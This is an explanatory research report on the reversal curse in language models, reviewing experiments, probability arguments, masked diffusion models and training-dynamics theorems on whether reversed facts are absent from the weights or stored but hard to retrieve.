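# The reversal curse: is the reversed fact missing from a model's weights, or stored but out of reach?

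## What is the reversal curse, and what are the two explanations?

The reversal curse is the failure of language models to use a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. A model trained on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" may correctly say who Uriah Hawthorne is but fail to say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and demonstrated it with invented facts.

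A language model is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. The standard training method is next-token prediction, in which the model receives the beginning of a text and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers call models that work from left to right in this way autoregressive. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts. Fine-tuning is a convenient way to put a new fact into a model because the experimenter knows exactly which sentences went in and in which order.

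Here, A is the item that came first in the training text, and B is the item that came second. A forward query gives the model A and tests whether it produces B, and a reverse query does the opposite. The direction depends only on the order of the text. If the training sentence had been "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", then "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" would be the forward query.

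The reversal curse is usually summarized as a model trained on "A is B" failing on "B is A", but the second statement doesn't always follow from the first. A whale is a mammal, but a mammal isn't necessarily a whale. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, therefore define the task by its relation. Training presents a fact of the form A–R–B, and the reverse query asks for A using the valid inverse of R, such as "child of" if the text had "parent of". If the learned fact supports no such inverse, a model that produced A from B would be making a mistake. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit only one person.

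### The experiments of 2023

The invented facts were about fictional celebrities. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate pairs of names and descriptions, such as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and split the pairs into three groups of thirty. The training data put the name first for one group, the description first for another, and used both orders, in separate documents, for the third. It included thirty paraphrases of each fact in each order used. The team then fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and tested them with questions and incomplete sentences that were not in the training data.

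Where training had put the description first, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the right name for 96.7% of forward queries. On the same facts it answered 0.1% of reverse queries, which gave the name and asked for the description. Where training had put the name first, the figures were 50.0% forward and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50% is partly a matter of scoring. Answers had to match exactly, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

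A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak association, because a name can become a thousand times more probable without becoming the most probable answer. So for the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also gave the model the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve fine-tuned models they tested (three runs at each of four sizes). The correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one in eleven of the twelve, but this pattern means little because all twelve used the same thirty facts.

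They also tried to eliminate the effect. They included the thirty celebrities with descriptions in both orders so that a model might learn that facts stated in one order also appear in the other, and extend this to the rest. No model did, but thirty facts are few to learn such a pattern from, so this null result is weaker than the others. Changing the training settings made no difference, nor did switching to Meta's Llama-1 or enlarging the data to 40,000 documents. In a further experiment, the team replaced the celebrities with instructions that linked a question to an answer. Llama-1 models scored above 80% on new cases when the instruction mentioned the question first, and below 7% when it mentioned the answer first.

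In a separate test without fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each of those parents, and it named the celebrity in 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied in the other direction, so it should be compared with 100% rather than 79%.

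Berglund and colleagues rightly call this second result tentative. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they labeled the questions forward and reverse on the assumption that most text mentions the celebrity before the parent. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. This is less of a concern because Llama-1 models without such training showed the same kind of gap.

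All of these models are now several generations old, but the fine-tuning result still holds for much newer models, at least small ones. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B on parent-child facts in one order at a time. It correctly answered at least 99% of the forward queries and at most 3% of the reverse ones.

### Absence or blocked retrieval

The reversal curse affects facts that a model must retrieve from its weights. GPT-3 could reverse a fact almost without error when the sentence was in the prompt, so the curse is unlikely to come from an inability to handle inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a controlled study published in 2026, also attributes the failure to the order of training rather than to such an inability. There are two competing explanations for the failure.

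On the **absence account**, reverse queries fail because training stored no reversed association. In this report, a reversed association means weights that raise the probability of A when B is given in a reverse query. Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation of this kind. An update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense for the same update to change the representation of B as well, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on any future need to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues prove a version of this claim for a single-layer model. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, go further, arguing that a left-to-right model uses the subject of a sentence as its lookup key, forms no corresponding key at the object, and so cannot natively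 express the reversed association. They ran their tracing experiments on a different kind of model, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text, so their claim about left-to-right models is an inference from architecture and earlier work.

On the **blocked-retrieval account**, the weights contain a reversed association, but ordinary reverse queries fail to activate it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) states this account most clearly. It uses "empty shelves" for facts the model never stored and "lost keys" for facts it stored but cannot retrieve. The paper classifies the reversal curse as a case of lost keys, mainly because the models tested pick the right answer from a list about as well for reverse questions as for forward ones.

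A network can store information that it fails to produce. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never generates it in a thousand attempts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) collects similar findings about language models that seem to have lost an ability but recover it after a different prompt or a few old examples. These cases show that blocked retrieval happens, but they are weaker evidence that it explains the reversal curse. The models that recovered a forgotten ability had once shown it, whereas the fine-tuned models of Berglund and colleagues had never produced the reversed facts.

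The comparison with random names does not establish that the reversed fact is absent, but it narrows the options. It counts against any reversed association strong enough for an ordinary reverse query to activate detectably. An association that such a query leaves wholly inactive would produce the same probabilities as no association. So if the reversed facts about the invented celebrities are stored, the block on retrieving them would have to be close to total. For real facts in large models, a partial block would be enough to explain why reverse queries succeed fairly often but less often than forward ones. Pretraining text may also have stated many real facts in both orders, in which case the reversed association exists because the model trained on it directly.

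### What "in the weights" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the fact is in the weights", which can make at least three different claims.

The weakest of them is that the reversed fact is *externally recoverable*, meaning that some procedure can compute it from the weights, whether or not the model ever runs that procedure. Any fact that the model reliably answers forwards meets this condition. An engineer who wants the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* can give the model each candidate name and stop when the description it returns contains the right title. With thirty invented celebrities, this takes at most thirty queries. In the same sense, a printed telephone directory contains the owner of every number, even though it is sorted by surname and someone starting from a number would have to read through it. All this is consistent with the absence account, so an outside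 procedure for extracting A is not by itself an argument against absence.

A stronger claim is that a *reversed association is stored*, like a second directory in the same volume, sorted by number, so that B leads to A without searching through all the names. This is the claim the two explanations disagree about.

Users care whether *the model itself can reach the fact*, which can only be answered for a given set of prompts and amount of computation. A model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can first write out intermediate text. It also doesn't need a stored reversed association to reach the fact. With enough room to work, it can go through candidate names one at a time, as the engineer did, recall the forward fact for each, and keep the one that yields B. We can call this inversion by search. Conversely, a model might store a reversed association but never reach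 the fact with any prompt that people actually use.

Calderon and colleagues use terms that don't match this distinction. They say that a model *encodes* a fact if more than half of its gradable responses are correct on at least one prompt that recreates the original context, meaning the source text up to the point where the second item appears. They say that it *knows* the fact if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, two direct and two reverse. The encoding test therefore covers only the forward direction, and a model could pass it with no reversed association. If that model then failed the reverse questions, the fact would count as "encoded but not known", but the absence account predicts the same failure. Their case for a blocked association has to rest on other results.

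### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists faced the same question about human memory sixty years ago. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called information *available* if it is in memory storage and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. Someone who hears a long list of familiar words can repeat only some of them. The rest might be gone from storage, or they might still be stored, but the person has no cue to retrieve them. Tulving and Pearlstone wanted an experiment that could distinguish these two possibilities.

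They used 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged in categories of one, two or four words, with each category name spoken before its words (for example, "weapons" before "bomb, cannon"). The students were told that they had to remember only the words, not the category names. At the test, half of each class received a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half received a sheet with the category names printed on it.

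The students given category names recalled more words from all nine types of list, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The largest gain came from the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where the names added 19.8 words, or 126%, raising recall from roughly a third of the list to three quarters. Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether the students might have been guessing, for example by writing down any weapon that came to mind, using norms for how often people give each word when they hear its category. For the list with the smallest significant gain, guessing would have accounted for about 0.16 of a word, less than a tenth of the actual difference.

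Both halves of the class had the same experience until the test began, so what they had stored by then must have been the same. Only the cue differed, so the words it brought out must have been available all along, in a form good enough to reproduce them. Tulving and Pearlstone insisted on this feature of the design, and they were therefore cautious about comparing recall, which is producing an answer unaided, with recognition, which is picking it out when it is shown. A recognition test shows the person the item, so success on it does not establish that they had stored enough to produce it.

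Later writers adopted the vocabulary. Koriat (2000) applies it to an acquaintance's name that one cannot recall now but may recall later or recognise among others. *When Context Changes* (2026) applies it to language models, explicitly as a computational analogy, without claiming a shared biological mechanism.

That caution is sensible for the reversal curse too. Language models have one advantage over a class of students for this method, which is that an experimenter can put every version of a question to the same weights. But Tulving and Pearlstone could assume that each student had taken in each word on hearing it, and asked only whether it was still there. With the reversal curse, the question is whether the reversed association was ever stored. Tulving and Pearlstone's cue also came before the word in the list, so cued recall ran in the order of learning, and their experiment does not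 show that a person can go from the second item back to the first. Berglund and colleagues point out that people do find backward recall harder than forward recall, but knew of no human effect as stark as the one in their models.

### What each account predicts

The standard of proof carries over to language models. To show that A was available, a researcher has to change something at the test, without supplying A, and see the model produce A. The four kinds of test that researchers have tried on language models meet this standard to different degrees.

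A held-out reversal test trains a model on many facts in both directions and on others only forwards, then asks reverse queries about the forward-only facts. The thirty celebrities with both orders were a small version of this test, and Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) run it on a much larger scale in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. The extra training changes the weights, but it contains no reversed statement of the facts under test. A probe is a small classifier or map that researchers train to read information from a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers must test the probe on facts outside its training data, since otherwise it could learn the missing pairs itself. Multiple choice tests recognition, so the correct answer, A, appears among the options. Thinking is text that a model generates before its final answer.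 It doesn't change the weights or add outside information, but it gives the model room to invert the fact by search.

The absence account is easier to refute than the blocked-retrieval account. A single clear case of a model producing A when given B, with no search and no help, would refute it for that fact. A defender of blocked retrieval can respond to any failure by saying that nobody has found the right cue yet. Blocked retrieval becomes testable only when its defenders specify the conditions under which retrieval should succeed. The last column below is based on the assumption that these conditions include practice, probes and thinking.

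| Test | If the reversed association is absent | If retrieval is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reversal test | Reverse queries about the held-out facts stay near chance, however much practice the model has had with others | Practice with other facts opens the route, and accuracy on the held-out facts rises |
| Probe | Hidden states computed from B alone carry no information about A | A probe can read A from those states although the model does not output it |
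| Multiple choice | The model succeeds only by working forwards from each option to B | The model succeeds even where it cannot work forwards from the options |
| Thinking | The model succeeds only through inversion by search, and does worse when A is hard to come up with as a candidate | A emerges without a run through candidates |

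## Does left-to-right prediction leave the reversed fact undetermined?

The absence account needs to explain why training would store a fact in one direction only, and the usual explanation is the training objective. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, saying that training on texts in which A precedes B raises the probability of B given A but doesn't guarantee the same for A given B. This correctly describes what training optimizes for, but it is less clear whether it tells us what the weights contain.

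### The chain rule

A left-to-right model gives a whole text a probability by multiplication. It takes the probability of the first token, multiplies it by the probability of the second given the first, then by the third given the first two, and so on. Such a product is called a factorization. The chain rule of probability guarantees that multiplying in any other order gives the same result, provided that all the factors come from the same distribution. For a text of two tokens there are two orders:

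p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

Let x₁ be A and x₂ be B, and ignore the words that would normally stand between them. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small:

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁)

The first term is small if the network gives A a high probability at the start of a text, and the second is small if it gives B a high probability after A. The loss has no term for the probability of A given B. Suppose two networks both predict *Abyssal Melodies* with probability 0.99 after "Uriah Hawthorne", and agree on how likely each name is to begin a text. When *Abyssal Melodies* comes first, one predicts "Uriah Hawthorne" with probability 0.99, and the other spreads its probability evenly over all the names in the training texts. Both have the same loss on those texts, so minimising the loss can't favour the network that predicts the composer correctly.

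This is compatible with the chain rule because the rule is about probability distributions, while a neural network is a function that turns a prefix into a list of numbers. Nothing forces the numbers it returns for one prefix to be consistent with those it returns for another. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that every order gives the same result for a true distribution, and then test how close real networks come to this. They had to train a separate network for each order, because a forward-trained model doesn't explicitly model the backward probabilities. Their 27 models were all versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience papers. The forward and backward models gave similar results, with the same texts being easy or hard to predict in both directions (the correlation was above 0.99), though the forward models did slightly better.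 Models trained on scrambled orders did much worse.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) found a similarly small gap on web text in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. The loss of a backward-trained model was 0.76% higher than that of a forward-trained one in English and 2.65% higher in French. Text is therefore nearly as predictable from back to front as from front to back for a model trained in that direction, but the reversal curse concerns models trained only from front to back.

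### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) formalize this argument in *The Factorization Curse*. A model suffers from the factorization curse if the product of its conditional probabilities in some other order differs from the product in its training order. For two tokens, this means the model's p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂) differs from its p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁). Such a model can predict perfectly in the training order and still do badly in another. They regard the reversal curse as one instance of the factorization curse.

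If Kitouni and colleagues are right, a training objective that covers every prediction order should remove the reversal curse. Their main candidate is uniform-rate masking, which hides a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all of them, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Over many rounds, this trains the model to predict every part of the text from every other part, which they show is equivalent to averaging over all orders.

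They compared the two objectives on three tasks. The first uses invented keys and values, each several tokens long. The models train on all the pairs and some of the queries, then answer the remaining queries. The second uses biographies of 10,000 fictional people in which the name comes before the birth date, and the reverse query gives the date and asks for the name. The third, WikiReversal, uses real Wikipedia passages and asks about either the item that came second or the item that came first. The WikiReversal models had about 100 million parameters and no earlier training. The figures for all three tasks are for exact answers.

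| Task | Left-to-right: forward | Left-to-right: reverse | Uniform-rate masking: forward | Uniform-rate masking: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Biographies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| WikiReversal | 14% | 4.3% | 11% | 7.9% |

The two synthetic tasks give the cleaner result. Kitouni and colleagues used different network designs for the two objectives, which could have caused the difference, but they report consistent results with a single design. Lv and colleagues compared the objectives more directly using GLM, a model that supports both next-token prediction and blank infilling, which restores a missing stretch of text from the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, with the names first. With next-token prediction, it answered 0% of the reverse queries at both sizes tested. With blank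 infilling, it answered 88% at the smaller size and 74% at the larger. The starting weights and the facts were the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything except the objective and the access it gives to text on both sides.

The WikiReversal results are harder to interpret. Uniform-rate masking does only a few points better than left-to-right training in reverse, and it does worse forwards. Kitouni and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a much larger pretrained model, which reached 21% forwards and 5.2% in reverse. Its reverse accuracy was about the same before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught it almost nothing in that direction. In a second version of the test, the training questions could include the forward counterpart of a held-out reverse question. The masked model answered 46% of the reverse questions correctly, and the small left-to-right model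 answered 6.2%.

Training on the other order also doesn't guarantee that a model can recall the reversed fact. When Kitouni and colleagues added a copy of every text with its tokens reversed, left-to-right models still scored 0% in reverse on the first two tasks. Names usually have several tokens, and a model trained on reversed tokens learns to write a name from end to beginning, which doesn't help it write the name normally. Reversing the order of whole names and values, while keeping the tokens within each in their normal order, did solve the key-value task. Masking at a fixed rate did poorly in both directions, partly because a long name is seldom hidden in full and its visible tokens reveal the rest. Even with uniform-rate masking, reverse accuracy on the biographies kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

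### What the argument leaves open

The argument from the loss shows only that training doesn't require a reversed association, so training could still produce one. Models learn many things that no term in the loss specifically rewards. The GPT-3 models of Berglund and colleagues could answer forward queries in wordings they had never seen, though their loss contained no term for those wordings. If a fact can spread to new phrasings without such a term, the lack of one can't fully explain why the fact doesn't spread to the reverse direction. The rest of the explanation has to come from how training changes the weights.

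The experiments don't show whether the reversed fact is missing from the weights or stored but out of reach. Both accounts predict that a left-to-right model will fail on reverse queries. The comparison with masking shows that the training objective makes a difference, but the objective could affect either what the model stores or what it can retrieve.

### The reversed answer by Bayes' rule

In one sense, forward training does determine the reversed answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of A given B as

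p(A | B) = p(A) · p(B | A) / [sum of p(A′) · p(B | A′) over every candidate A′]

Left-to-right training fits every term on the right-hand side. Suppose there are only three names, and the model gives them prior probabilities (how likely each is before the title is given) of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It gives the title *Abyssal Melodies* a probability of 0.01 after the first name, 0.9 after the second and 0.02 after the third.

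| Candidate | Prior | Probability of the title after the name | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Second name | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.968 |
| Third name | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.014 |

The products add up to 0.279, and the second name accounts for about 97% of that. Although the first name is more common, the title is much more likely given the second name. Getting this answer required no training on reverse queries. But it did require running the model three times and combining the results, which a model doesn't automatically do when it receives the title in a question. The calculation is inversion by search with the priors added, so it shows only that the reversed fact is externally recoverable.

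The search is trivial with three names, but with a million it takes a million forward recalls to answer one question, while the forward question takes only one. At a thousand names a second, the search would take almost 17 minutes.

The forward probabilities also have to be more accurate than before. Suppose that the million names are equally likely before the title is considered, and that the title has a probability of 0.9 given the right name and one in a million given each wrong name. Those one-in-a-million errors are far too small to affect any forward query, but together they add up to about 1.0, so the right name's share falls to 0.9/1.9, or 47%. It is still by far the most probable single candidate, and a search that kept only the best one would find it. If a few hundred wrong names each gave the title a probability of 0.01 instead, the right name's share would be much lower.

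All this assumes a list of candidate names. Without one, the sum covers every string of tokens that could stand in the name's place. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion strings of three tokens. Researchers face the same sum when they steer generated text. They can use Bayes' rule to weight the next word so that it fits some later event, but as *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) explains, this involves aggregating over all possible continuations. The paper therefore replaces the language model with a simpler one for that step. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) makes the more general claim that the only tractable way to draw on a left-to-right model's knowledge is to generate text from a given beginning.

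For some kinds of information, there may be no efficient method. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out that the chain rule applies to every distribution but doesn't limit how much computation its factors require. Their example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A text that gives the output of such a function and then its input is hard to generate from left to right but easy from right to left.

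Papadopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with multiplication, using texts that gave two prime numbers and then their product. A model trained to read these texts backwards received the product first. The product determines both primes, but the model extracted less than one of the roughly thirteen bits needed to identify the larger prime.

Facts about people are different from factoring. The backward model failed to factor even when trained on it directly, whereas GPT-3 learned to go from a description to a name almost perfectly when the training text had that order. A phone directory sorted by number is no bigger than one sorted by surname. So the reversed fact isn't hard to store, or to look up once stored, but working it out from the forward facts takes a lot of computation.

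A model could conceivably do the whole search in the single pass that produces the first word of its answer, because a network compares its input with many stored patterns at once. Its weights would then have to match B against the stored facts and raise the probability of A, which is what a reversed association is. So a model that must answer at once can't use Bayes' rule to get from B to A unless it already stores the reversed association.

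### A reverse question is a new sentence

A further problem with using the chain rule to explain the reversal curse is that the rule only relates different ways of predicting the same string. Predicting the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" in the opposite order means predicting the earlier words from the title at the end. "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" is a different string, with the title in a different place and some new words, and the model has to predict what comes after it.

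A left-to-right model can only take input of the second kind. Even in the two-token case, prompting it with B gives its estimate of the probability that A comes next in the text "B A", whereas the chain rule relates probabilities for the text "A B". If the training texts always put the name first, "B A" never occurs among them, and a perfect model of those texts could continue the prompt B in any way. A model could therefore satisfy the chain rule in every order for every sentence it had seen and still fail the reverse query. To succeed, it must also treat the question and the sentence as being about the same fact.

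Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a reverse question may add new tokens. They make what they call a weak assumption, that such differences matter little compared with the names and relations involved. This is a reasonable working assumption, since language models cope well with rewording. But their definition concerns the probabilities of a fixed string, while their experiments test answers to new questions. Luo and colleagues criticise several earlier studies of word order for a related confusion between reversing the logic of a statement and reversing its tokens.

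### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models show how much the training objective matters. They generate text by filling in a row of masks in any order, and their training is close to the uniform-rate masking of Kitouni and colleagues. If only the objective mattered, they should have no reversal curse. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA 8B, on parent-child facts in one order at a time. It answered 48.3% of reverse queries correctly when the parent came first in training and 43.7% when the child did. Llama-3.1 8B, a left-to-right model of the same size, scored 15.9% and 6.9%. On a broader set of facts about entities, LLaDA scored 81.5% and Llama 2.8%. LLaDA's advantage is large, but it still did better on forward queries in all three cases, scoring 76.7%, 87.7% and 92.3% respectively.

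Jeon and colleagues argue that the objective doesn't explain even this partial success. Masking the sentence "A is B" can produce "[blank] is B", which teaches the model to recover A when B is to the right of the blank. In the reverse query, "B is [blank]", B is to the left. Learning to predict the words of one sentence in every order doesn't train the model on a different sentence, so something else must explain how the learning transfers.

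Their theory of what does so covers a model with one layer of attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on information at other positions. Let the blank be at position *i* and B at position *j*. The amount that B adds to the score of A at the blank is then

α(i, j) · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored measure of how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much of that support reaches the blank. Most current models encode position as the distance between two tokens and use it only to compute attention. In these models, Y(A, B) is the same wherever B appears, so the two sentences use the same stored value.

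Jeon and colleagues prove that training on "[blank] is B" raises Y(A, B), and that a small update to the stored evidence lowers the loss on "B is [blank]", even though the model never trained on it. Retrieval also depends on attention. For RoPE, the most common position encoding, they show that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, but this result relies on a statistical assumption that they don't claim holds in practical models.

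Jeon and colleagues then changed only the position encoding. On sequences of ten tokens, all the one-layer models in this test got at least 98% of forward queries right. In reverse, the model scored 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the stored evidence, 43.1% with RoPE, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance. The training objective was the same in all three, so it can't explain the differences. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0%, in line with a result called weight asymmetry, in which left-to-right training strengthens the path from A to B and leaves the path from B to A unchanged. The proofs don't extend to deep models, so in LLaDA the researchers could only check for the signs that their theory predicts. They found those signs, including a steady rise in the probability of the correct reversed answer during forward-only training.

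The ability to hold a reversed association doesn't guarantee one for every fact. Guo and colleagues inserted new facts into LLaDA and a second masked diffusion model, Dream, by rewriting weights in their early layers. An edit in the forward direction worked for about 95% of the facts in each model when the query repeated the original wording. Accuracy on reverse questions hardly moved, from 22.35% to 22.52% in LLaDA and from 20.26% to 20.13% in Dream. When Guo and colleagues also wrote in the reverse direction, and fitted both directions to several partly masked versions of the sentence, reverse accuracy rose to 63.2% and 83.6%. (On a separate test, in which the models judged reversed statements, the forward edit alone brought gains of 8 and 14 points. A judgement question can show the model both items, so this may not require a path from B to A.)

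The forward edit that Guo and colleagues made to LLaDA fits the absence account better than blocked retrieval. They describe the edit as something the reverse query can't reach, and they found that reverse questions activate about 8% of it. But they had fitted the edit to make the model produce B on reading A, so activating it more strongly would push the model towards B, which the reverse question already contains. The architecture could store a reversed association, but the weights held none for the new fact until the researchers added one.

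Forward-only training improved LLaDA's reverse answers in one study, but a forward-only edit did not improve them in the other. This is probably because masked training on "A is B" sometimes hides A, so the model learns to predict A from B, while the edit only trained it to predict B. If so, masked training that never hides A should leave the reversal curse in place.

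## Does gradient descent store the reversed association?

The loss doesn't measure whether a model has learned the reversed fact, so whether training stores it anyway depends on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights of nearly all neural networks. At each step, gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step that makes B more probable after A also made A more probable after B, the reversal curse would not occur.

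In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out what these steps do in two models simple enough to allow proofs.

### A model with one matrix

The simpler of the two is a bilinear model, which reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed vector, a list of *d* numbers that represents it. Training can change only one thing, a square matrix of weights called Θ. After token x, the model gives token y this score, or logit:

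logit(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each one and divides each result by the total. In the simplest case, every vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the logit formula just looks up one entry in the matrix. If x is token number *i* and y is token number *j*, the logit of y after x is Θᵢⱼ, and the logit of x after y is Θⱼᵢ. The forward fact and the reversed fact therefore have separate entries, on opposite sides of the diagonal.

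When the model trains on the pair (x, y), one step of gradient descent adds the following to Θ:

η · x (y − ȳ)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, and ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them after x. Since x has a 1 only in position *i*, the step changes only row *i* of the matrix. Θᵢⱼ goes up, because y was the right answer, and the other entries in that row go down. Θⱼᵢ is in row *j*, so it doesn't change.

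Zhu and colleagues use random vectors instead of vectors with a single 1. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. The step changes the reversed entry, the logit of x after y, in proportion to this overlap, so the entry changes only very slightly.

### A four-token example

Suppose that the vocabulary consists of two names, a1 and a2, and two titles, b1 and b2. Training on "a1 b1" has put a 5 in the entry for a1 followed by b1, and everything else is 0. (Real training would also push the rest of that row below zero.)

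| Token the model receives | Logit of a1 | Logit of a2 | Logit of b1 | Logit of b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward query uses the row for a1. Since *e*⁵ is about 148.4 and *e*⁰ is 1, b1 gets a probability of 148.4/151.4, or about 0.98. The reverse query uses the row for b1, which contains only zeros, so all four tokens get a probability of 0.25, as they would in an untrained model.

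Anyone who can see the whole matrix can still find the composer of b1 by reading down the b1 column, where the only number above zero is in the row for a1. The fact is therefore externally recoverable, by inversion by search on a very small scale. But the model never reads down a column when it answers a query, because multiplying the matrix by the input token's vector always selects a row. Transposing the matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, would give a different model that answers the reverse query but fails on the forward one. Researchers have looked inside real models for relations whose matrices can be inverted in this way.

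In this model, the reversed fact is missing from the weights. The reverse query reads an entry that training never filled, and the model has no other way to get from b1 to a1.

### The two theorems

The proofs cover a training set of *n* pairs. All but one of the pairs appear in both orders, (x, y) and (y, x), and the remaining pair appears only as (x₁, y₁). The reverse loss is −log p(x₁ | y₁), which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Zhu and colleagues' first theorem compares it with the training loss at any time during training:

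reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

The exponent ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if the vectors have enough dimensions. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its starting value.

The second theorem covers any target for the training loss, however low, and any level of reverse loss below log(*m*/2), where *m* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It guarantees that, with enough dimensions, the reverse loss is still above that level when the training loss reaches its target. A reverse loss of log(*m*/2) means that the right answer has a probability of 2/*m*, only twice that of a random guess. Both theorems hold with high probability over the choice of random vectors. They also apply to a previously trained model, as long as it starts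 with roughly chance-level probabilities for all *n* pairs in both directions.

The training data follows the pattern of a held-out reversal test, but a bilinear model can't store a general rule that pairs of this kind are reversible, because each pair has its own two entries. Since y₁ never comes first in a training text, nothing trains its row. The theorems therefore show that a lookup table doesn't generalise from some reversals to others. A deep network might, since it can use the same weights to process many facts.

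The proofs also require vectors with far more dimensions than the thousands used in real models. For ten pairs and a vocabulary of twenty tokens, the formula gives more than 10¹⁶ dimensions, even when ε is close to 1. This is probably a weakness of the proof technique and not of the conclusion, because Zhu and colleagues still found the reversal curse in experiments where the vectors had far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens.

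Forcing the matrix to be symmetric would give every forward association a reversed one. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the loss treated both directions alike, a model trained on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

### From one layer to many

Zhu and colleagues' other model is a single-layer transformer. It trains on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Again, some pairs appear in both directions and others in only one. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for queries in the trained direction, but never rises above one divided by the size of the vocabulary for queries in the untrained direction. As before, this is because the answer depends on one row of a matrix, and the row that the reverse query needs keeps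 its starting values.

This result assumes that every name is a single token, that the matrix starts at zero, and that training can adjust each of its rows independently. It also assumes that the last token of a prompt can't draw on its own content through attention. In a three-token sentence, the last token of the prompt is the arrow, so the model's prediction depends only on the name before it. A model that has learned "Tom → John" will then give John the same high probability after "Tom ←", which asks a different question. It can't learn that two relations are inverses if neither of them affects what it predicts. (For sentences that spread the relation over two tokens, attention has something to choose between. Zhu and colleagues reach the same result there, but they need further assumptions, including that attention settles on the name.)

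Deep networks don't have these restrictions, so for them the experiments matter more than the proofs. Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 200 invented pairs, 140 in both directions and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models predicted the training sentences almost perfectly, but on average over ten runs they did no better than chance on the 60 untrained directions. The result was the same with 12 or 48 layers, vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, names of two or three tokens, and several ways of encoding position. The curse disappeared when the prompt included the forward statement, as it did for GPT-3.

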